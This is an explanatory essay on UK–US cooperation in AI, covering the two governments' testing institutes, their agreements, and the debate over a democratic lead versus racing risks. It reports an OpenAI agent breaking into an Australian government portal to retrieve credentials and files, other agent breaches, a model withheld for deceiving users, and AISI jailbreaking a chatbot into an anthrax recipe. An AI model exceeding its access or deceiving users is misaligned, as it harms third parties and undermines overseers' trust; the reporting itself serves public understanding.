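# UK–US cooperation on artificial intelligence: the case for it, the case against it, and the forms it could take

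## The two countries, their AI institutions and their agreements

The United Kingdom and the United States cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) through joint declarations, two government institutes that test AI models, and much older ties in defence and intelligence. The relationship is unequal because American companies build most of the world's leading AI systems, and Britain needs American permission or goodwill to examine many of the most important ones. Britain does have strong researchers and the better-funded of the two institutes. The two governments have disagreed more openly since 2026 about whether AI needs international rules.

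### Models, chips and who has them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The usual examples are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments take an interest in these models largely because their skills can be used for harm as well as good. For example, a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for attackers.

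Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from advanced chips in data centres. Training a frontier model uses many thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Because chips are physical goods, a government can count them or stop them at a border.

Model weights are the numbers in an AI model that are adjusted during training. They are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies those files has the model without having paid to train it. Most American frontier developers keep their weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. A foreign customer or a foreign government's tester can therefore question a model for months without having a copy to use once access ends.

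Most of these assets are American. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American, as are Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips (factories in Taiwan make most of them), and Amazon and Microsoft, which along with Google rent out much of the world's compute. Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Gemini, has its headquarters in London, but Google owns it, which is presumably why *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, describes Britain as home to no major AI developer. British policymakers point out that their AI industry ranks third in the world, behind those of the US and China, according to an opinion article in The Geopolitics. Britain also has leading universities, a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, and the AI Security Institute.

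### The two institutes

Both governments founded a body to test frontier models in 2023, and both have since taken the word "safety" out of its name.

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and became the AI Safety Institute that November. According to the OECD (2026), it was the world's first government-backed AI safety body. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Kyle said its work would not change, but his department announced that the institute would stop looking at "bias or freedom of speech" and would set up a team on criminal misuse (The Independent, *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). Its remit still includes the risks that models could copy themselves or evade human control. In July 2026 the prime minister announced AISI's transfer from the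 science and technology department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*).

Much of AISI's work involves attacking AI models to find their weaknesses. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a session in which four AISI experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they had an algorithm send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. AISI reports such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness. AISI also publishes research.

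The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order by President Joe Biden. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*, its new duties include evaluating American and adversary systems for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, representing American interests against "burdensome" foreign regulation, and working to "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". Britain's AISI has no comparable brief to promote a national industry, so the two bodies are less alike than their joint projects suggest.

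By October 2026, CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently because President Donald Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", an order covered in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The new name does not indicate what the centre tests. Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, to mean AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task.

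Neither institute can order a developer to do anything. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give AISI binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and she announced no new powers (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Other US government offices do have binding powers. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that CAISI had tested the technology but had little influence on the decision.

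Transformer considers AISI more effective than CAISI. It cites the technical documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models that summer, which list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The comparison may be a little unfair to CAISI, because companies' documents may omit findings that officials pass on privately, and in June the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments.

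AISI is clearly the better funded of the two. It gives its funding as £66 million a year, or about $88 million. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press story *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer puts the ratio lower, at almost six to one. The gap could widen or narrow. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the spending. Budget slides from NIST show a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, and a bill in Congress would write the centre into law with $20 million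 a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, besides people in policy and operations. Transformer reports that this is over three times CAISI's workforce, which would leave the American centre with a few dozen people. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job in April 2026, and his successor resigned within months. The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to transfer three senior officials there. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while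 others think that being near the president might bring it attention and a bigger budget. Britain's institute therefore has a natural partner that is small, has no permanent director and is increasingly tied to the White House.

### Treaties, memoranda and company agreements

A treaty binds states in international law. Treaties are slow to negotiate, and legislatures usually have a say before they take effect, but a government that breaks one commits a legal wrong against the other party rather than just changing its policy. The Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958, under which Britain and the United States exchange information about nuclear weapons, is a treaty in this sense.

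A memorandum of understanding, such as the two countries' 2024 memorandum on testing AI models, is a written statement of what governments intend to do, normally without legal force. Officials like memoranda because they can conclude them quickly and amend them without a vote, but either side can let one lapse. An agreement's wording tends to indicate its legal status, because the parties to a treaty "shall" do something, while governments in a memorandum or a political declaration "intend" to do it or to explore it.

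Voluntary arrangements with companies involve only one government. They are the least secure kind of agreement, but Britain's most valuable form of access depends on them. AISI examines models before release because developers such as Google and Anthropic have agreed to let it. CAISI has relied on similar agreements, including some with xAI, Google and Microsoft whose details the Commerce Department removed from its website in May 2026 without explanation. A company can end such an arrangement when it likes, and it also has to consider its own government's wishes. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to hold back new models from AISI, it broke no promise to Britain, because the companies had made the promises.

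### From the Atlantic Declaration to the access dispute

The main events are these:

- June 2023: Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and President Biden announce the Atlantic Declaration, an economic partnership that includes AI.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park.
- April 2024: the two governments sign the memorandum on joint testing of models.
- February 2025: both decline to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.
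- September 2025: they conclude a technology deal, with a commitment to closer work between AISI and CAISI.
- September 2026: they agree a defence partnership, and in the same month fall out over AISI's access to new American models, which the White House restores in October.

The Atlantic Declaration was partly a substitute for a free trade agreement, which The Geopolitics recalls Britain had wanted and the Biden administration would not pursue. The two leaders instead announced a programme of work across technology, economic security, data, clean energy and defence, with senior officials from the White House and Downing Street to meet twice a year. The UK government's text of *The Atlantic Declaration* contains little on AI itself. The governments promised to "accelerate" their cooperation, with a focus on safe and responsible development, and the United States undertook to attend Sunak's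 planned summit at a high level. The surrounding passages are more specific, covering joint research on semiconductors and quantum technology, complementary export controls, and measures to keep British and American investment from building up the military technology of "countries of concern". Much of later AI policy falls under those headings, although the declaration lists them separately from AI.

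Sunak hosted the summit that November at a symbolic site, the wartime codebreaking centre Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration set no binding limits. The summit's more lasting result was the creation of AISI and, later, of similar bodies in other countries.

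At the Paris summit fifteen months later, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on AI safety and inclusion. The Geopolitics read this as a sign that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, meant to follow Trump in playing down regulation and concentrating on adoption. If so, the alignment did not last. In September 2026 Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, proposed a "single set of global principles and standards" for AI, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The two governments' dispute over access to AI models became public that week.

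### Five things that "cooperation" can mean

People who call for Britain and the United States to cooperate on AI may mean quite different things, and an argument for one kind of cooperation often does not support another.

The least demanding form of cooperation is exchanging information, such as what a government has learned about a model's weaknesses or an attempted theft. A British minister promised in a statement to the UK Parliament that AISI would share its research with allies, and the 2025 technology deal added an exchange of staff between the institutes. The sender gives up little except secrecy, but that secrecy matters when the information describes how to break a model's safeguards, because others may try to steal it.

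Aligning rules requires more, because each country has to change its own laws or standards to fit the other's. Export controls are one case where this may be worthwhile, because if one ally bans the sale of a sensitive product and the other does not, the buyer switches supplier. The two countries would also have to decide whose rules to adopt. Washington would probably prefer American ones, since CAISI has been instructed to secure American dominance of standards.

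Sharing access means letting a partner use a model before its release, compute or, at the extreme, model weights, while retaining ownership. The owner can later withdraw access. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model. By September Anthropic had told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model's successor, Mythos 5.1.

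Joint development is harder to undo, because partners who run a research programme or build a military system together each gain people who know how it works. Neither partner can take that knowledge back from the other in the way it could cut off access to a system. Joint development also requires a great deal of trust beforehand, and an agreement about who pays and who owns the result.

Finally, countries can agree to restrain themselves, each giving something up on condition that the others do too. In remarks that 10 Downing Street published as *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, Burnham called for an international agreement of this kind, requiring that humans always keep control of AI, with independent experts to check how developers manage the risks. Restraint can conflict with some other kinds of cooperation. A joint laboratory could speed up the development that a joint limit would slow,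 and two allies that pool their models and chips to stay ahead of China may find it harder to persuade China to accept a limit.

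## The argument that democracies should coordinate on AI

Most published arguments for allied work on AI concern democracies in general. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the best-known one in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI. He developed the idea in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, explained why such a lead would matter in his book-length series *Situational Awareness* (2024), chiefly in the chapter *The free world must prevail*. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a 2024 paper by Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues for Stanford's Hoover Institution, proposed that allies study hostile uses of AI together and prepare defences.

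In its strongest form, the combined argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI may give the countries that have it decisive military and economic power. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both argue this at length.
2. The gravest dangers of AI (cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control) cross borders. All of these authors take such dangers seriously, and Amodei wants governments to coordinate their rules because of them.
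3. The world will be worse off if authoritarian states get the most powerful AI first. Amodei and Aschenbrenner again make the case.
4. Democracies acting together can hold a lead and use it to make AI safer. The plan for getting a lead is mostly Amodei's, and the account of how it would help safety is mostly Aschenbrenner's.
5. Britain and the United States are the natural core of such a group. Zelikow and colleagues come closest to saying this, though only about threat assessment and defence.

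### The authors' interests

Several of these authors stand to gain if governments believe them. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells the technology he calls decisive. The coalition he describes would need much of it for cyberdefence, intelligence and weapons research, and would keep advanced chips from Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He also asks for laws that would subject Anthropic's own models to outside testing and let the government block their release, which is harder to explain by self-interest. Lawfare pointed out in 2024 that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis, and a course page at Aalborg University gives the fund's size as more than $1.5 billion. Eric Schmidt, one of the Hoover authors, used to run Google.

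The authors are not fully independent of one another either. Amodei thanks two of the Hoover authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, for comments on drafts of his 2026 essay. Matheny headed the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, when the Hoover Institution published the paper, and the physicist Max Tegmark notes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that RAND and Amodei use the same name for the strategy. These connections make their agreement weaker evidence, so testimony from outside this group deserves extra weight. More of that testimony supports the claim that AI's dangers cross borders than the claim that AI will decide military power.

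### Whether AI will decide military power

Amodei expects AI to become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He suggests that a government with 100 million of them could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to making drones and 10 million to weapons research, and still have 70 million for other work. He thinks a country three years behind in AI might fare like medieval swordsmen against Second World War marines.

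Aschenbrenner explains the reasoning further using the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in areas such as guided munitions, sensors and night sights. He supposes that superintelligent systems would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each calendar year would then bring at least ten years of progress, so a lead of two or three years would be worth about as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq. He adds that if AI systems improved themselves fast enough, a lead of months might suffice.

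The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on how much AI speeds up military progress. If AI only doubled the pace, a two-year lead would equal a four-year lead at the old pace, which seldom decides a war.

A sceptic can therefore accept that AI will be very capable and still expect its military effects to be gradual. The coalition of 1991 had not only invented night sights and guided bombs but also spent decades paying for them, manufacturing them and training crews to use them. Brilliant AI weapons designers would still need test ranges, factories and raw materials, and would have to deal with generals who prefer the equipment they know. Nuclear weapons are another obstacle, since a country that is losing a conventional war can threaten to use them. Aschenbrenner briefly grants that frictions could slow things down, but thinks a decisive advantage would not require "godlike"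 advances. On nuclear weapons, he suggests that better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build interceptors by the thousand. This is the most speculative part of his case, since an attacker would have to find almost every weapon and could lose a city for each one it missed.

One better reply to the sceptic than Aschenbrenner's is that some military power now consists of software, which needs no factory and can be copied in minutes. Amodei considers the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview a turning point because it showed that frontier models threaten financial systems and critical infrastructure through hacking. He is not a neutral judge of his own product, but the US government's decision to use export controls against Mythos suggests that officials also regard such models as strategic goods. A lead of months could therefore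 matter in cyber operations even if tanks and aircraft change slowly.

A different reply is that slow effects can still be large, and that the institutions needed to deal with them take a long time to build. Zelikow and colleagues take no position on how soon AI will match human ability across all tasks, and they cite the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's observation that new technologies usually start out primitive and become important through long improvement. They still want governments to start at once on the staff, secure computers and testing methods for judging the worst threats, because nobody can assemble these in a crisis. A gradualist can accept all of that but should reject a sprint for a lead. If military effects take twenty years to arrive, a few months' lead is worth little in most fields, and there is time to negotiate with rivals.

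The forecasts give some reason to take the faster view seriously. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that "powerful AI" is likely if current trends continue for only another year or two, which points to 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner's forecasts are old enough to check in part. In *The Project*, another chapter of his series, he predicted in 2024 that AI agents would start widely automating software engineering by 2027 or 2028. By Amodei's account, models were already writing most of the code at major AI companies by mid-2026. Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, but this forecast was, if anything, too cautious. Forecasters with no stake in the industry disagree about when AI will reach broader milestones, and good forecasts about software are weak evidence of how fast armies change. The premise is only that AI *may* confer decisive power, so a serious chance is enough to support it.

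### Dangers that cross borders

The clearest evidence that AI's dangers cross borders is an accident in June 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website. The Indian Express reported in *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?* that observers saw it as the first known case of an AI system hacking a government network.

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It gave the model research questions to answer from published statistics, including one about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble finding the figure, then found a way into the non-public part of a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare,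 the country's public health insurance. According to OpenAI's statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) largely reproduces, the model ran commands there, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own in search of the figure.

OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian bodies, most of it less serious. Agents found an exposed access key at Victoria's health department and used it to query a reporting system. A model obtained configuration data and logs from a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales through a public mapping tool. Agents tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

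The damage appears to have been small. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the Medicare portal as containing private information, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its contents non-sensitive, and neither his government nor OpenAI found evidence that anyone's medical records had been opened. Albanese also said there was no suggestion that foreign actors were involved. The model was doing benign research and tried to get around a barrier it encountered.

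The incident is useful evidence because there was no attacker. OpenAI, an American company, was training a model for its own purposes when the model compromised a system in Australia without being told to. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing earlier activity after its agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It told Australia on 10 September, in an email to a general government address. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, but according to Albanese his government had received no earlier notice from anyone. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the intrusion and for its handling of it. The company has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, and it paused training that involves tool use for its most capable models.

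Other cases suggest that this was more than one company's lapse. Smalley and Greig report that Anthropic's agents had compromised the systems of at least three organisations, which Anthropic did not name, and that OpenAI's agents had tried and failed to breach the website of the US Department of Education. In late September OpenAI decided not to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it tended to deceive users on purpose. These events show capable systems doing things their developers had not authorised, in places they were not watching, though they fall far short of the catastrophe that people usually mean by "loss of control".

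Australia's response shows how much one country can do alone. Albanese announced in November that AI companies would have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, and that a new regulator would evaluate models and impose penalties. Legislation is due in 2027, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to tell a victim. A fine may well influence a company that wants Australian customers, but the regulator will struggle to inspect a training run in the United States unless the company or the American government helps.

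The evidence is thinner for biological weapons. A contagious pathogen crosses borders, as COVID-19 did, but it is uncertain how much AI would help someone make one. Aschenbrenner points to North Korea, which the US government believes has a dedicated biological weapons programme but limited ability in genetic engineering, and he worries that AI would remove that limit. Amodei wrote in June 2026 only that serious biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber ones. AISI's anthrax test showed that a developer's safeguards can fail, but making a weapon takes much more than a recipe.

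These shared dangers alone would be a reason to cooperate with every country that builds advanced AI, including China. Zelikow and colleagues want China to join international discussions of AI safety, but they want a smaller group of allies to do the secret work.

### Why it might matter who comes first

The argument is limited to democracies because of what its proponents believe authoritarian governments would do with a lead in AI. Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI inherently favours democracy. He expects it to make propaganda and surveillance, both tools of autocrats, much more effective. In his 2026 essay he adds that an automated drone army could carry out unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse.

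Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could remove almost every threat that has ended dictatorships in the past, and so fix one government's beliefs in place indefinitely. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police officers, who can mutiny or stand aside during mass protests. Robotic police programmed to obey one leader would do neither. He lists the Chinese Communist Party's abuses, but says his case does not rest only on democracies having better values. He doesn't claim to know what the right values are, and he wants to preserve the competition and experiment through which societies correct their mistakes.

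That reasoning also counts against any government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove, including an elected one. Amodei accepts this. He would require coalition members to renounce AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home, and one of his proposals for the United States is a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. Democracies might not keep such promises, but the premise holds if courts, elections and a free press make them less likely to abuse a lead. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions and that it might behave responsibly, but he argues that the risk is too large to take.

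### The entente strategy and the uses of a lead

Amodei calls his plan the "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use its advantage as both a stick, through military superiority, and a carrot, by offering a growing number of countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI in return for supporting the coalition. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until accepting the same offer served them better than competing. Amodei hopes the result would be an "eternal 1991", with democracies as dominant as they were when the Soviet Union collapsed.

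He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 initiative, which helped countries develop peaceful uses of nuclear technology if they renounced military ones. Zelikow and colleagues discuss a similar bargain for AI without endorsing it, and they note that Atoms for Peace had notable successes and failures.

The 2026 version is more detailed and puts more emphasis on safety. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate model testing so that companies face compatible rules and regulators learn from each other. They would also defend one another, spread the economic benefits (by harmonising the approval of new drugs, for example) and cooperate if AI caused mass unemployment. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. Membership would start with like-minded democracies,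 then open to any country prepared to meet the standards, ideally the whole world.

Aschenbrenner explains in more detail than either essay how being ahead of China would make AI safer. He expects that the builders of superintelligence will at some point need to slow down, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can control it, or to divert much of their compute to safety research. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. A coalition with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still be eighteen months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it probably wouldn't pause.

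He considers an early treaty with China a poor substitute because a country that cheated could gain too much. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a secret programme to build more would have changed little. If countries had almost no warheads, or if technology were changing rapidly, a secret programme could give the cheat an overwhelming advantage, and he thinks AI resembles that situation. He would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would get a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and in return would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

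This part of the argument assumes that democracies can hold a lead, but Aschenbrenner himself gave reasons to doubt this. He wrote in 2024 that China could already make adequate chips, that it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and that American laboratories were so insecure that China could steal their methods or model weights. Zelikow and colleagues warned the same year that the best model with freely downloadable weights might be Chinese. Amodei argued in 2026 that the United States was ahead overall and credited export controls with much of that lead. If he is right, the lead depends partly on policy, and allies that sell chipmaking equipment can affect whether it lasts.

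The argument also assumes that democracies would use their lead to work on safety, but their own companies may be competing too closely to do so. A two-year lead over China does little to help Anthropic pause if OpenAI is a month behind it. Aschenbrenner concedes in *The Project* that Western companies would have to coordinate to use any of their lead this way, and that competition could push all of them to rush. He proposes a national project, directed by the US government, in which the leading laboratories more or less merge. Amodei would instead require independent tests and let the government block unsafe models. Without some such arrangement, a democratic lead would give companies time to be careful but would not ensure that they used it. Critics such as Tegmark reject the strategy altogether, partly because pursuing a lead may itself start the race that makes caution impossible.

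### From "democracies" to Britain and the United States

The argument so far is that AI may be decisive, its dangers cross borders, authoritarian dominance would be worse, and democracies can hold a lead and use it well. If all of this is true, democracies have good reason to coordinate, and the United States must be among them because its companies build most frontier models. But the argument gives no reason to choose Britain in particular. It would also support an American partnership with Japan, or a coalition of twenty countries with no inner circle, and Amodei gives Britain no special place when he describes his coalition. The reasons usually given for choosing Britain are Google DeepMind, AISI, and the trust built up through intelligence sharing.

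Britain and the United States have exchanged secret intelligence since the Second World War, so each has experience of protecting the other's secrets. No other country could build this trust quickly. But Canada, Australia and New Zealand belong to the same arrangement, so the trust is a better argument for cooperation among all five countries than between two. It also may not extend to AI. Zelikow and colleagues warn against extending AI defence work to the Five Eyes as an "automatic reflex", since that alliance grew out of the particular needs of signals intelligence. They do think it offers lessons in counterintelligence and in building trust across borders. They also recall that close wartime collaboration between Britain and the United States on nuclear weapons broke down before the two countries repaired it. The September 2026 dispute over AISI's access to new models is a more recent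 sign that trust in one field does not guarantee access in another.

DeepMind gives Britain a large community of researchers who have built frontier models, which few other allies can match. Defence work needs people with that experience. But having these researchers in Britain gives the government much less say over the models themselves, because DeepMind's owner is American.

AISI is the strongest of the three reasons. Zelikow and colleagues thought in 2024 that Britain might be ahead of the United States in sensitive security evaluations of AI models. They recommended keeping and expanding the coalition that the British and American institutes had begun, citing the character of the companies, their workforces and the location of key scientists. CAISI has since become a weaker partner, which has raised Britain's relative value as a tester but lowered the value of the partnership. Other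 governments willing to spend as much as Britain could also build a comparable institute in time, and ten countries and the European Union agreed in 2024 to form a network of such institutes.

Britain adds little to the coalition's control over chips. It is not on Zelikow and colleagues' list of the countries that dominate the hardware supply chain outside China, which are the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. Taiwan has the factories, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment and many of the specialised materials. If the Netherlands or Japan refused to restrict its exports, China could buy equipment that the coalition wanted to deny it. If the coalition lost Taiwan's factories, it would lose most of its own supply of chips. If Britain stayed out, the export controls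 would work nearly as well, but the coalition would lose its best-funded public tester of frontier models.

Being able to make chips does not qualify a country to replace Britain as the United States' partner in handling secret findings about how to misuse a model. Taiwan is a particularly difficult case because neither Britain nor the United States has formal diplomatic relations with it, which rules out an ordinary treaty, and because China claims the island and might seize the factories. Since the countries that make chips are not necessarily the ones suited to secret work, Zelikow and colleagues propose separate groups. A small group, starting with Britain and the United States, would assess threats and develop defences. Zelikow and colleagues also think it worth considering, but do not yet endorse, a wider group of suppliers that might use its control of hardware to make other countries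 accept safeguards.

A British–American core makes sense for testing models and studying threats, as long as Washington lets British testers see the models. To control chips, the United States needs Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan more than it needs Britain, which would be a useful supporting member.

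## Whether seeking a lead makes catastrophe more likely

Amodei and Aschenbrenner want democracies to get ahead in AI so that they have time to be careful. Their critics think the attempt to get ahead creates much of the danger. A rival that sees a coalition forming may hurry, and developers in a hurry take fewer precautions. An alliance could then leave its members with less time for safety work than they had before.

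### Tegmark's objection

Tegmark wrote *The AGI Entente Delusion* in 2024 in answer to Amodei. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He argues that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and that they are also far from knowing how to align it, meaning to give it goals that match humanity's interests and that it keeps as it improves itself. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls the contest for AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either builds a system that nobody can control.

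This objection combines a technical claim, that we will not learn to control AGI in time, with a political one, that a Western push for AGI "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one. A reader can accept either claim without the other. Someone who thinks control is achievable will see an ordinary arms race, which may be worth winning, while those who expect China to race whatever the West does will see little to gain from Western restraint.

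Tegmark proposes that countries go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people reach specific goals. Each government would set safety standards, as it already does for medicines and aircraft, and developers would have to show quantitatively that their products met them. AGI would stay off the market until a developer could show this. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, since neither government wants one of its own companies to build something that overthrows it. They could then harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow. He calls the result a détente, which could begin without a treaty.

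Readers who replied to the essay online found its alternative weaker than its criticism. One pointed out that a controllable assistant could still help someone build an uncontrollable system, and Tegmark answered that the standards would have to ban unrestricted assistants too. Another complained that he had defined tool AI as controllable AI, so his advice amounted to building AI safely. A third asked where OpenAI's o1, then a new model, would fit, since nobody could give a numerical guarantee for it. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because the standard, applied strictly, would have barred products already on sale, and a government has less reason to adopt a rule unprompted if it expects to lose an industry by doing so.

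### What a lead can buy

Supporters of a lead mostly accept that powerful AI could escape control. They reply that a country can stop and check its work only if nobody is close behind, and that a rival may ignore an invitation to stop. Even some firm opponents of racing grant that one country alone cannot stop for long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

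A leader might be able to pause for longer than the size of its lead suggests before a follower catches up. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that a follower advances partly by learning from the leader, and that it has less to learn as it catches up with a leader that has stopped. He starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that halted. For both figures to hold, about 81% of the follower's progress must at first come from the leader's discoveries. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not measure China's progress.

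Supporters also think that a permanent dictatorship armed with AI would be about as bad as losing control, and more likely. When a reader raised this, Tegmark replied that it would still be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. Another reader pointed out that a dictator can rule through AI only if somebody can control AI. If the chance of keeping control is 20%, for example, the chance of an AI-powered dictatorship cannot exceed 20%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard AI is to control. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, according to Scher and colleagues, whereas Tegmark thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will find a way to control AI in time if companies simply keep scaling.

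*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the kind of rivalry between companies that could waste a national lead. Three laboratories go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they compete, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan again takes both figures from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a common rule on how much compute the laboratories may spend on research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Requiring each laboratory to put a quarter of its compute into safety, with no limit on speed, would cut the risk only to about 54%.

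American policy currently resembles the weaker of those two rules. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. The risk figures depend on his assumptions, but the accord gives no company a reason to give up any of a national lead in order to be more careful.

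### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition reduces safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

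Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The maximum capability μ sets how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. If μ is high, teams differ widely in skill, and cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

The calculation is easiest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting another team win. In return it accepts an extra risk ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

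*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. Armstrong and colleagues also solved two cases in which the teams know more. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when μ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
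| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
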